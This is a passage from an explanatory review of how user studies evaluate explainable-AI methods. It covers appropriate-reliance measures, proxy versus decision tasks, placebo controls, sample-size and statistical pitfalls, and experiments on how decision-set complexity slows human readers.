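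Response time is also misleading because a fast answer may come from a clear explanation or from a participant who did not read it. For this reason, Lage and colleagues analysed times only for correct answers. A slower answer may also be better, for example when an explanation makes a loan officer reconsider a bad recommendation.

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect. Of the 97 papers reviewed in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, 31 measured trust and 25 used a task to test understanding. Across the reviewed studies, explanations tended to make people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on how well they did on tests of understanding. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, ratings correlated with accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. Lage and colleagues found that participants were more satisfied when they responded faster, but point out that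 online workers earn more per hour if they finish sooner and may simply have liked the quicker questions.

Ratings also only partly predict what people do with advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they would rely on the system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed them. Following advice more often is also not an improvement if some of the advice is wrong.

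### Appropriate reliance

People rely on advice appropriately if they follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure this. In 20 of them, participants made a decision, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. Suppose a loan officer does this for 100 applications:

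| First decision | AI's advice | Applications | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

The officer's accuracy rises from 70% to 79%. The usual measure of overreliance, the share of wrong advice that the officer ends up following, is 80% (16 out of 20), but in ten of those 16 cases the officer had made the same mistake before seeing the advice.

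Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023 that count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree at first:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = changes to correct advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the AI right = 15/20 = 75%

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct decisions kept ÷ cases where the person was right and the AI wrong = 4/10 = 40%

This officer is good at accepting correct advice but bad at resisting wrong advice. Both numbers are needed because an explanation can raise one and lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples led to a higher RAIR than feature-only explanations, but a lower RSR than no explanation.

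A single combined score hides such trade-offs. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the paper, the higher score should therefore not be taken as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

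An experiment needs many cases to estimate the RSR precisely, because only 10 of the officer's 100 applications contribute to it. Measuring RAIR and RSR may also change the behaviour that researchers want to study, because participants must commit to an answer before they see the advice. Committing first is known to make people think harder about the advice, so an officer who sees the application and the advice together may be easier to mislead.

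### Where a proxy task and a decision disagreed

Many researchers use simulation tasks because they hope that people who can predict a model's output will also make good decisions when using the model. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) sets out this assumption as a chain in which a good mental model leads to appropriate trust and good performance.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether results carry over from one kind of task to the other. They showed people on Mechanical Turk photographs of 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time. For half of the plates, it explained its answer with four photographs of plates it classed as similar. For the other half, it listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

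In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. They were shown the true fat content so that the task would not test their knowledge of nutrition. In the other experiment, 102 people answered the question themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its answer, and 65 saw its answer with each kind of explanation in turn.

| | Similar plates | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
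| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Correct predictions when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Mean trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| **Deciding with the AI's advice** | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Mean trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |

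The prediction results alone would have misled a designer. In that task, the explanations seemed to work equally well, and people preferred similar plates. When people made the decisions themselves, they had the opposite preference, even though similar plates were clearly better at helping them reject wrong advice. The ratings from the decision task would also have been misleading, since people preferred and trusted the AI whose mistakes they caught less often.

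Explanations of either kind helped somewhat. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its answer alone and 74% with both its answer and an explanation. But even with explanations, they did no better than the AI alone.

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to mental effort. People predicting the AI's answer must study its explanation, whereas people judging a plate of food can skip the explanation and accept the answer. Participants in the prediction task had rated the ingredient lists as more demanding, so those making decisions may have been more willing to skip them. An interview study fits this account. In it, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which forced them to attend to the explanations, and 8 of them preferred similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*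 (2022) also supports this account, since it found that explanations reduced overreliance more when they made the AI's mistakes easier to see.

The experiment is weaker evidence against forward simulation in general. Participants could see the true answer, so anyone who ignored the explanations and always predicted that the AI would be right would have scored 75%. The actual average was 64%. A better-designed simulation task might have detected a difference between the explanations. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between explanations in either task. The two tasks' results differed only for wrong advice, which each person received just three times per explanation. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

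### Prediction as a minimum requirement

Simulation tasks can be defended as a minimum standard. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) concede that their tasks are artificial, but argue that a model should not count as interpretable if people cannot work out its output or say how a small change to the input would affect it. They give the example of a defence lawyer who wants to check a client's risk score and argue about how much small changes in the client's details would alter it.

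In one experiment, researchers analysed the answers of 930 people, who each worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a formula that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability) and a very small neural network. For each model, participants first calculated the output for one input, then said what the output would be after a slight change to that input. Someone guessing at random would have been right half the time.

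| Model | Calculated the output correctly | Correct after a small change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% |

For the neural network, participants did better than chance at the calculation, using a worksheet with a blank for every step. When asked about the changed input, they had no blanks to fill in, and their answers were not distinguishable from guessing after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. This lends some support to *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), which argues that people can reproduce a process without understanding it. Some participants spent more than 30 minutes on the network's calculation, which few users would do in practice.

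Passing a simulation test is therefore not sufficient for understanding, as Slack and colleagues accept by calling it a lower bound. Whether it is necessary depends on the use. The defence lawyer must be able to predict the score, but according to Speith and colleagues, people can assess an output without being able to predict it. A loan officer who learns that a refusal was based on the applicant's postcode can object to it without knowing what the model will do with the next application. If officers given that explanation fail a simulation test, a designer has reason to reject the explanation for users like the lawyer. The designer would still need an error-finding or decision task to know whether it helps officers catch bad refusals.

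## Controls, sample size and statistics

Suppose loan officers who see counterfactuals catch more bad refusals than officers who see heatmaps. The counterfactuals may be better, but the officers who saw them may have had more experience, easier cases or a clearer screen, or they may have been lucky. Controls are meant to rule out differences in experience, cases and screens, and statistics show how much of the result could be due to luck.

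### Assigning people to formats

If officers chose their own format, the keenest might all choose the same one. Random assignment prevents this, so experience and every other trait differ between the groups only by chance, which a statistical test can allow for.

In a between-participant comparison, each person sees one format. In a within-participant comparison, each person uses all of them, so differences in ability largely cancel out and the experiment needs fewer people. But people carry over what they learn from one format to the next. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, anyone who had worked out the peaks and valleys would have known the rule when the next set of heatmaps appeared, so the researchers showed each person only one level of correctness. Randomising the order of the formats balances practice and fatigue, but it doesn't remove what people have already learned.

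Excluding participants after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. Baer and colleagues checked that people understood the instructions before assigning them to groups, and turned away anyone who failed twice. If they had excluded people afterwards for doing badly, the group with the most confusing heatmaps might have lost the most people, leaving unusually able participants.

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught people chess tactics with different explanations and afterwards excluded test attempts that were unfinished, took over five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes, leaving 208 of 371. The filter kept 56% to 57% of attempts in every group, which is reassuring, but some of the excluded attempts may have been ones where an explanation had failed to teach anything.

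### Baselines and placebo explanations

In a decision task, people who see a model's output with an explanation may do better than people working alone simply because they saw the output. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), in which people guessed ages from photographs, therefore had two control groups, one without the model and one that saw only its predictions. Only the comparison with the second group isolates the effect of the explanation.

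A no-explanation baseline can help a designer decide whether to explain a model, but not which method to use. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) surveyed 100 papers that proposed methods for generating counterfactuals. Twenty-five tested their method on people, typically against no explanation, and only seven compared it with another method.

People may do better with an explanation than without one even if its content doesn't help them. They may look more carefully at a case, or feel more confident, just because an explanation is on the screen. A control group that sees a placebo explanation, which looks like a real one but contains no useful information, gets the same effect without the content.

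*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) reports an experiment that used a placebo, with 796 people on Mechanical Turk. In each of ten trials, participants saw two models' price predictions for the same Airbnb listing, the error of each prediction, and a bar chart of each model's important features. They then chose the model they expected to be more accurate on new listings. The researchers had trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, and tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the right answer.

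One group saw charts of SHAP values. Two others saw charts of the weights of linear models, one trained with an L1 penalty (lasso) and the other with an L2 penalty (ridge). The placebo group saw random weights in the same style of chart. Within each group, some people worked with "dense" data, which had 19 numeric features, and others with "sparse" data, which added eight more features, mostly categorical ones such as room type.

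| Correct choices | SHAP charts | Lasso charts | Ridge charts | Random charts (placebo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse data | 69.5% | 54.3% | 46.7% | 60.2% |
| Dense data | 52.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% | 49.5% |
| Overall | 61.6% | 54.2% | 50.9% | 54.8% |

On the sparse data, the placebo group, who saw random charts, were right 60.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Dinu and colleagues suspect that they chose the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them, although the instructions warned against relying on this. That strategy would have been right in six of the ten sparse trials and five of the ten dense ones, which is very close to the placebo group's scores. SHAP's advantage on the sparse data is 19.5 percentage points over guessing but 9.3 over the placebo. Lasso did slightly better than guessing but 5.9 points worse than the placebo, and ridge did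 13.5 points worse than the placebo.

SHAP's remaining lead may not be due to the explanations either. The paper's appendix reports that, on the sparse data, the two models behind the SHAP charts had accuracies of 0.65 and 0.29 on the New York test listings, while the two ridge models had 0.61 and 0.46, so participants with SHAP had a much larger difference to detect. The experiment is good evidence that a feature attribution can fail to help, but it is a poor basis for choosing SHAP over ridge.

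Researchers can also use a placebo to test their measure of success. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Shymanski, Brue and Sen asked 189 people to work out the best age to start claiming a US Social Security pension in invented cases. Participants saw the best age after each of ten practice cases. One group of 63 got no explanation. A second group got a placebo, such as a statement that filing at 70 would pay the most in the long run. The third got a reason they could apply to other cases, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later for larger monthly payments. All three groups then did ten test cases without explanations.

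Participants who had received reusable reasons missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years after placebos and 2.87 years after no explanation. The difference was statistically significant against the placebo group but not against the group without explanations, though participants given reusable reasons earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than either group. The placebo group was about as satisfied with the AI agent as the group given reusable reasons, so a designer who relied on satisfaction ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more effective explanations.

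The two experiments used different kinds of placebo. Shymanski and colleagues consider random or false explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline. Random weights can mislead people, so a real explanation might beat them just by doing no harm. But a random chart takes as much study as a real one, while people can skim a sentence that repeats the answer. The pension experiment also included a group that saw no explanation, which shows whether the placebo itself did harm. Dinu and colleagues had no such group.

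### Removing other clues

In the Airbnb experiment, the displayed errors gave people a way to choose a model without using the explanation. Other clues can be in the explanation itself, for example if a heatmap always highlights the left side for one class and the right side for the other. Baer and colleagues prevented this by placing the planted feature at a random position regardless of the curve's class. They also used equal numbers of each class, so anyone who always gave the same answer would score 50%.

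Participants can also succeed without the explanation by using what they already know. Researchers can avoid this by inventing the subject matter, as Lage and colleagues did with their aliens, or by choosing a subject few people know. Shymanski and colleagues chose pensions partly for this reason, and hardly any participants called themselves experts. But experienced loan officers, for example, would use their knowledge to question a strange explanation, and an experiment on an unfamiliar subject cannot measure how well they do this.

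An explanation's appearance can also affect the result. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey in which pilot participants were confused because heatmaps from three methods had very different graphics. The survey's designer redrew them all in one style. This is right for comparing what the methods highlight, but anyone who plans to use the original graphics should test those.

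A pilot can also reveal problems with motivation. In the pilot for the chess experiment, participants earned a bonus only for puzzles solved without errors, and they stopped making a careful effort once they had made a mistake. Shymanski and colleagues changed the bonus so that each mistake cost 20% of it.

### How many people to test

Even with perfect controls, two groups will rarely have exactly the same average. Before recruiting anyone, researchers can calculate how large a real difference must be for their experiment to have a good chance of detecting it. For two groups of equal size, the approximate formula is

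δ = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β) × σ × √(2/n)

Here δ is the smallest difference the experiment can reliably detect, σ is the standard deviation of people's scores and n is the number of people in each group. The risk of reporting a difference when there is none is α. The risk of missing a real difference of size δ is β, so power is 1 − β. The two z values come from the normal distribution.

Baer and colleagues needed a value for σ, the standard deviation of participants' accuracy, before they had any data. They assumed that a participant's accuracy was equally likely to be anywhere from 35% to 95%. The standard deviation of a uniform distribution is its width divided by √12, so σ = 0.60/√12 = 0.173. They planned for 50 people per group, 80% power and a one-tailed test for a drop in accuracy at α = 0.05.

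The calculation has three steps:

1. The difference between two group averages has a standard error of 0.173 × √(2/50) = 0.0346. This is how much the difference would typically vary if they repeated the experiment with new people.
2. For a one-tailed test at 0.05, z₁₋α is 1.645. An observed drop therefore has to exceed 1.645 × 0.0346 = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points, to count as significant.
3. If the true drop were exactly 5.7 points, half of all experiments would miss it. For 80% to detect it, the true drop must be larger by another 0.842 × 0.0346 = 0.029, since z₁₋β is 0.842. The total is 0.086, or 8.6 percentage points.

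Because n is under a square root, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people, or 200 per group.

The answer also depends on the guess for σ. The standard deviation turned out to be 0.237 in the group with 100% correct heatmaps and 0.179 in the group with 85%. With those values, the experiment had 80% power only for a difference of about 10.3 points. The observed difference was 6.6 points. If that is the true difference, a new experiment would need about 125 people per group to have the planned power. The low power explains much of why the comparison was inconclusive.

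Researchers can make a small sample look sufficient by assuming a large effect. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) justified two groups of 21 by assuming a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. If scores vary as much as Baer and colleagues assumed, that is almost 14 percentage points. Under the same assumption, the 20 people per explanation setting in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) are also enough to detect only a similarly large difference. Such experiments can identify a format that is much better than another, but they will miss most of the smaller differences that might decide between two reasonable methods.

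### Testing several differences at once

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. With five independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. An experimenter who compares enough formats will therefore probably find one that appears better by chance.

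The simplest correction for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Shymanski and colleagues used Tukey's test, which adjusts for comparing every pair of groups and loses less statistical power than Bonferroni. Any correction makes real differences harder to detect, so researchers should account for this when choosing the sample size.

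Baer and colleagues planned five comparisons and did not correct for multiple testing, arguing that each comparison addressed a separate question. This is reasonable for a designer who wanted the answer to one particular comparison all along, but less convincing for someone who picks out the significant results from all five. Correcting for five comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.01, and all three significant drops in accuracy would still pass. But the researchers ran two tests per comparison, and correcting for all ten would lower the threshold to 0.005. The drop between 85% and 70% correct heatmaps (p = 0.006) would then just miss it.

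### When a test finds no difference

A non-significant result may mean that two formats are equally good, or that the experiment was too small to tell them apart. In the chess experiment, Shymanski and colleagues found no significant difference in satisfaction between people who received placebos and people who received useful explanations, and concluded that the two were equally satisfying. But only 32 people in one group and 35 in the other answered those questions. By the formula above, a one-tailed comparison of groups that small has 80% power only for differences of at least 0.6 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed a noticeable difference in satisfaction.

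To show that one format is not much worse than another, researchers can use a non-inferiority test. They first choose a margin Δ, the smallest drop in performance that would matter. The test then starts from the assumption that the true drop is at least Δ, and the researchers look for evidence against it:

t = (Δ − observed drop) / standard error

Researchers can rule out a drop of Δ or more at the 5% level if t = (Δ − observed drop)/standard error is above about 1.66 for groups of this size. Baer and colleagues set Δ at 0.10. Between 70% and 55% correct heatmaps, the observed drop was 0.019 with a standard error of 0.026, so t was 3.1 and they could rule out a drop of 0.10 or more. Between 100% and 85%, the observed drop was 0.066 with a standard error of 0.042, so t was only 0.8 and they could not rule it out.

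They combined this with the ordinary test for a drop, which gives four possible conclusions:

| | Can rule out a drop of 0.10 | Cannot rule out a drop of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Significant drop** | Small but detectable | Meaningful reduction |
| **No significant drop** | No meaningful difference | Inconclusive |

The label "meaningful reduction" is generous for the drop between 85% and 70% correct heatmaps. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 14.2 points, so the true drop may be too small to matter.

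Baer and colleagues' planned sample gave them 89% power to rule out a drop of 0.10 if there was no true drop. Showing that an explanation requiring fewer resources is good enough can therefore take as many participants as showing that a more demanding one is better.

An equivalence test extends the idea to both directions, to show that neither format is much better than the other. In the pension experiment, Shymanski and colleagues used one to compare placebos with useful explanations. Satisfaction with the agent was the same to within half a point on a seven-point scale, though this result was only just significant (p = 0.048). For people's ratings of how much the explanations had helped them, the data were too imprecise to show either a significant difference or equivalence.

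The result of an equivalence test also depends on the margin. Shymanski and colleagues concluded that placebos and no explanation led to equivalent test errors, using a margin of 0.5 years. But the useful explanations reduced the average error by only 0.35 years compared with no explanation. A margin wider than that benefit is too loose to show that a placebo has no meaningful effect. Researchers should choose the margin before they see the data, based on how a difference in error would affect the people who use the system.

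### Repeated answers from one person

Most experiments ask each person many questions, and it is tempting to count every answer as a separate piece of evidence. But someone who has understood the model will get most questions right, so one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If each person gives m answers and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number of answers = total answers / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

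In Baer and colleagues' group with fully correct heatmaps, 51 people gave 1,020 test answers and were right 69% of the time. If all the answers had been independent, people's scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.10. The actual standard deviation was 0.237, so the variance was about five times as large. For estimating the group's average, the 1,020 answers were equivalent to only about 194 independent ones. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing one score per person.

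Counting answers can also make a planned sample look larger than it is. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* calculated that it needed 546 guesses per group, and collected about 828 from some 83 people. If each person's ten guesses had a correlation of just 0.1, they would carry as much information as about 436 independent guesses, fewer than the 546 planned. The later analysis did adjust for differences between people and between photographs, so the shortfall affects the experiment's power more than the validity of its results.

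The questions cause a similar problem. Dinu and colleagues used ten listings, and some were much easier than others. They therefore fitted a multilevel model, which estimates an ability for each person and an easiness for each listing along with the effects of the formats:

Pr(correct) = logit⁻¹(ability + easiness + effects of format and other factors)

The function logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The listings accounted for more variation than the participants did. With another thousand participants, researchers could estimate performance on these ten listings more precisely, but they would need more listings to learn much about performance on others.

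### Deciding on the analysis in advance

Researchers make many choices after collecting data, such as which answers to exclude, which outcome to emphasise and which groups to compare. In the chess experiment, the score combined the number of moves with the time taken, and other combinations would have been just as defensible. If researchers try several analyses and report the one that gives a significant result, the p-value understates how often chance alone would produce such a result, even if they acted in good faith.

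Collins, in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, blames this freedom for many of psychology's failed replications. In one large review that Collins cites, only 36% of psychology papers replicated. The remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, sample size, exclusions and analysis before they collect data. Readers can then see what was planned, though a preregistered experiment can still have a weak control.

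Researchers can still explore their data if they say so. Baer and colleagues preregistered their comparisons of accuracy and labelled their analysis of people's written answers exploratory. The finding that some people predicted the AI well but described the wrong pattern is therefore more tentative than the main result and would need a new experiment to confirm it.

### What most studies do

Many published experiments lack these safeguards. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies. They report that most of the studies are not reproducible, do not discuss limitations, include no comparison with a baseline or placebo explanations, and poorly represent real users and applications. They call for higher standards and for the AI community to value good user studies more.

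Peters and Carman, in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 papers published between 2012 and July 2022:

| Finding | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No reason given for the sample size | 194 of 220 | 88.2% |
| No power analysis, among purely quantitative studies | 111 of 126 | 88.1% |
| At least one conclusion about people or users in general | 150 of 220 | 68.2% |
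| No sign of a check for technical background, among studies of lay users only | 107 of 152 | 70.4% |

The missing check matters because people with a background in computing can respond differently to explanations. If many of the "lay users" recruited online are programmers, a format that suits them may confuse ordinary loan applicants.

The figures on sample size are the easiest to interpret, since a paper either gives a reason for its sample size or does not. Some researchers may have done a power analysis without reporting it, but Peters and Carman point out that they had every reason to mention it. The 68.2% is harder to interpret because it partly reflects writing style. A single sentence such as "users prefer diverse explanations" was enough for a paper to be counted, even if it stated its limits elsewhere, while the past-tense "users preferred" could have kept it out.

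Peters and Carman also found no significant link between broad conclusions and larger samples in the quantitative studies (p = 0.061), and took this as a sign that many of the conclusions lacked support. But a non-significant result is weak evidence that there is no link, and the link became significant when they excluded papers that had not been peer-reviewed (p = 0.027). Even a large sample would not justify a broad conclusion if everyone in it came from the same narrow group.

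An experiment can still be useful without a power analysis. If the paper reports the size of each group and the standard deviation of its scores, a designer can use the formula above to work out which differences the experiment was likely to detect, and so how much weight to give a result of "no difference".

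## Which kinds of complexity slow people down

A decision set can be hard to use because it has many rules, the rules are long, some rules define terms that others rely on, or the same condition appears in several places. A regulariser can penalise any of these, but each penalty limits what the model can learn and may make it less accurate. A designer would therefore like to penalise only the kinds of complexity that slow readers down the most.

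A group based mainly at Harvard University has twice measured how complexity slows people down. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, asked people only to verify outputs. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, added simulation and counterfactual questions and recruited more people.

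### Rules about imaginary aliens

Participants in both rounds read that a machine-learning system had studied a group of aliens. In the recipe experiments, the system had learned which foods each alien liked in various settings, such as at the weekend. In the medicine experiments, it had learned which drugs suited an alien's symptoms. The researchers wanted the recipes to feel low-stakes and the medicines high-stakes, but they kept the logical structure of the rules the same and changed only the words. Each question was about a new alien, and an on-screen dictionary listed which foods counted as grains, or which drugs as antibiotics.

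The researchers wrote these rules by hand instead of taking them from a trained model, which let them vary one kind of complexity at a time. Each round had six experiments, because each kind of complexity was tested once with recipes and once with medicines.

| | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Verification | Simulation, verification, counterfactual |
| People recruited per experiment | 100 | 150 |
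| People kept for the analysis | 70 to 88 | 52 to 70 |
| **Size:** lines | 2, 6 or 10 | 2, 5 or 10 |
| **Size:** output terms per line | 2 or 5 | 2 or 5 |
| **Cognitive chunks** | 1 to 5 | 1, 3 or 5 |
| **Repetition:** appearances of the relevant conditions | 1 to 5 | 2 to 5 |

Output terms are the foods or drugs on the right-hand side of a rule. The researchers varied these rather than the conditions on the left because readers can scan the conditions quickly but have to read the outputs in full. Repetition is how often the conditions that are true of the alien appear in the rules. If "weekend" appears in five lines, a reader may have to check all five.

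A cognitive chunk is an intermediate concept, defined from the inputs, that a reader can handle as one unit. Suppose an alien wants fruit and grains at the weekend if it is coughing or checking the news. There are two ways to write this:

| Version | Rules |
|---|---|
| Named chunk | coughing or checking the news → windy |
| | windy and weekend → fruit and grains |
| Chunk written out | (coughing or checking the news) and weekend → fruit and grains |

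The researchers expected named chunks to be faster, since the reader does not have to go through the same long condition wherever it recurs.

### Seconds per line and per chunk

The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for correct answers. A dagger marks estimates that stay significant after a Bonferroni correction for all the tests in the same paper.

| Change to the decision set | 2018, recipes | 2018, medicines | 2019, recipes | 2019, medicines |
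|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8† | +3.3† | +1.0 | +1.2† |
| One more output term per line | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4† |
| One more chunk | +8.4† | +4.6† | +5.9† | +6.0† |
| Chunks written out instead of named | −15.3† | −11.8† | −7.9† | −13.0† |
| One more repetition | +2.4† | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

In the 2019 experiments, an extra chunk slowed people down by about six seconds and an extra line by about one. Lage and colleagues conclude that designers should pay most attention to chunks, then to size, and least to repetition. They point out that existing methods for learning decision sets are designed to reduce the overlap between rules, which amounts to penalising repetition.

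Chunks and lines are not comparable units, however. The researchers made sure that participants needed every chunk to reach the answer, so each one added a step of reasoning, whereas participants could often just scan an extra line and dismiss it. If a lending model defined five terms and a typical applicant's case involved only one, each of the other four might take the loan officer much less than six seconds.

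The relative effect of lines and chunks on response time also changed a good deal between rounds. A chunk added as much time as five or six lines in 2019, but only about as much as one and a half to two lines in 2018. This difference is enough to reverse a choice between two models. Suppose decision set A has ten lines and one chunk, while decision set B is equally accurate and has five lines and three chunks. By the 2019 estimates, A's five extra lines add 5 to 6 seconds and B's two extra chunks add about 12, so people would answer faster with A. By the 2018 estimates, the extra lines add 19 seconds and the extra chunks 17 for recipes, and the lines add 16.5 seconds and the chunks 9 for medicines, so people would answer faster with B.

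The different tasks may explain some of this. It may also matter that longer decision sets in 2019 had no more places where a relevant condition might be. According to Lage and colleagues' longer technical report, each input appeared three times in the rules whether the set had two lines or ten. Both rounds support the claim that extra lines and extra chunks slow readers down, but the same group got very different ratios with similar materials, so a designer should be wary of using either ratio as the relative weight of two penalties.

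The 2019 paper found no significant effect of repetition, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a slowdown. Calculated from the paper's p-values, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of one more repetition is about −1.5 to 3.2 seconds with recipes and −1.3 to 5.1 with medicines. Both intervals include the slowdown of more than two seconds that Narayanan and colleagues had found, which was significant with recipes. They also include slowdowns well above that from an extra line. Both rounds are therefore compatible with a small slowdown from repetition. Over the ranges tested, extra chunks still clearly slowed people more than repetition did. Going from one chunk to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two appearances to five added an estimated 3 to 6.

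### Swapped labels

The 2019 paper contradicts itself about the effects of size. According to the text, the number of lines and the number of output terms significantly affected response time only with recipes, but according to the results table, they did so only with medicines. The technical report has the same contradiction. Three other statements in the text about a single domain are also the reverse of the table. For instance, people rated written-out chunks as easier only in the recipe experiment according to the text, but only in the medicine experiment according to the table. Since every such statement is reversed, somebody probably swapped the two labels in either the table or the text.

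The mistake matters little to a designer, because the two estimates for an extra line, 1.0 and 1.2 seconds, differ by far less than their margins of error. The same is true of the estimates for output terms. The fact that only one domain passed a strict threshold is not evidence that size matters differently for recipes and medicines.

### Why naming a concept slowed people down

In all four experiments on chunks, people answered faster when the rules repeated a long condition than when they gave it a name. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that named chunks made the decision set harder to scan, or that people prefer to work out an answer in one long line rather than two short ones. To use a named chunk such as "windy", the reader has to find the line that defines it, decide whether it applies, remember the result and then look for the lines that use it.

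Each named chunk also adds a line to the decision set, and the sets contained three chunks on average, so the named versions were about three lines longer. At the 2018 rate, three lines account for 10 or 11 seconds, which is most of the difference. At the 2019 rate, they account for only 3 or 4 of the 8 to 13 seconds, so the extra looking-up probably also slowed people down.

The result may not hold for intermediate concepts that readers already know. The psychologist George Miller pointed out that "CIAFBINSA" is easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA, because people already know the three agencies. Nobody in the alien experiments already knew "windy" as a word for coughing or checking the news, whereas a doctor who reads "diabetic" in a rule doesn't need to look up the definition. Consistent with this, Lage and colleagues cite an experiment by Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate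 concepts that people could recognise sometimes made simulation faster.

Names should also be more useful the more often they recur, because the reader can work out the concept once and reuse the result. In the 2019 experiments, each named chunk appeared only twice. If a model invents its own intermediate concepts and uses each once or twice, its designer has reason to write them out in full. The experiments provide little evidence about familiar concepts that appear throughout a long decision set, and Lage and colleagues propose testing familiarity and frequency of use next.

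### Accuracy

The 2019 experiments found no significant effects on accuracy, perhaps because participants slowed down to avoid mistakes. But going from two output terms to five lowered the estimated odds of a correct answer by about 30% with recipes (p = 0.077) and 33% with medicines (p = 0.011). Neither result is near the corrected significance threshold of about 0.0008, so chance could easily explain both, but they are no evidence that long outputs leave accuracy unharmed.

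In the 2018 medicine experiments, people made more mistakes as the number of lines grew and fewer as the number of chunks grew, and both trends remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity may make people think more slowly and carefully. If so, a designer who penalised chunks to save time might lose some accuracy. The accuracy gain did not reappear in 2019, so this is only a possibility, but it is a reason for experimenters to report both time and accuracy.

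When the researchers set a time limit in pilot experiments, accuracy fell sharply because participants preferred guessing to running out of time. A nurse on a busy ward may be closer to that situation than to the main experiments, and an extra chunk might cause such users to make mistakes rather than slow down.

### Hand-written rules and selected readers

Lage and colleagues wrote one decision set for each combination of levels, so their results on size come from just six logical structures, with the words shuffled between questions. Perhaps the ten-line sets happened to be awkward for some reason other than their length. The agreement between recipes and medicines shows that the subject of the rules made little difference, but it doesn't rule out this possibility, because both used the same structures. To find out whether other decision sets behave the same way, researchers would need to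 test many more, preferably ones an algorithm had learned from data.

In the pilots, speed and accuracy depended on whether participants saw rules or paragraphs, and on whether a rule began with its condition or its conclusion. The researchers used the layout that gave the highest accuracy and satisfaction. A designer who presents rules as paragraphs may therefore find that each extra line slows people down by a different amount.

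Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but kept only 367 (41%) in the analysis. Nearly all of the others had failed to answer a full set of three practice questions correctly. In 2018, when participants had only one task to learn, the researchers kept 75%. The exclusions do not bias the comparison between short and long decision sets, because each participant saw both, but they do limit who the results apply to. The people who remained could handle logical rules after a short tutorial, and an extra chunk may slow the average loan applicant by far more than six seconds. The researchers argue that real users of such models would be experts with more training. That is a fair defence for a model used in a hospital, but not for one whose decisions must be explained to the public.

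Participants earned a flat $3 for a session that took 19 minutes on average, so they probably worked as fast as they could while staying accurate. Users without this incentive may read more slowly and double-check more, in which case each line would add more time.

### Two features or eight, visible or hidden

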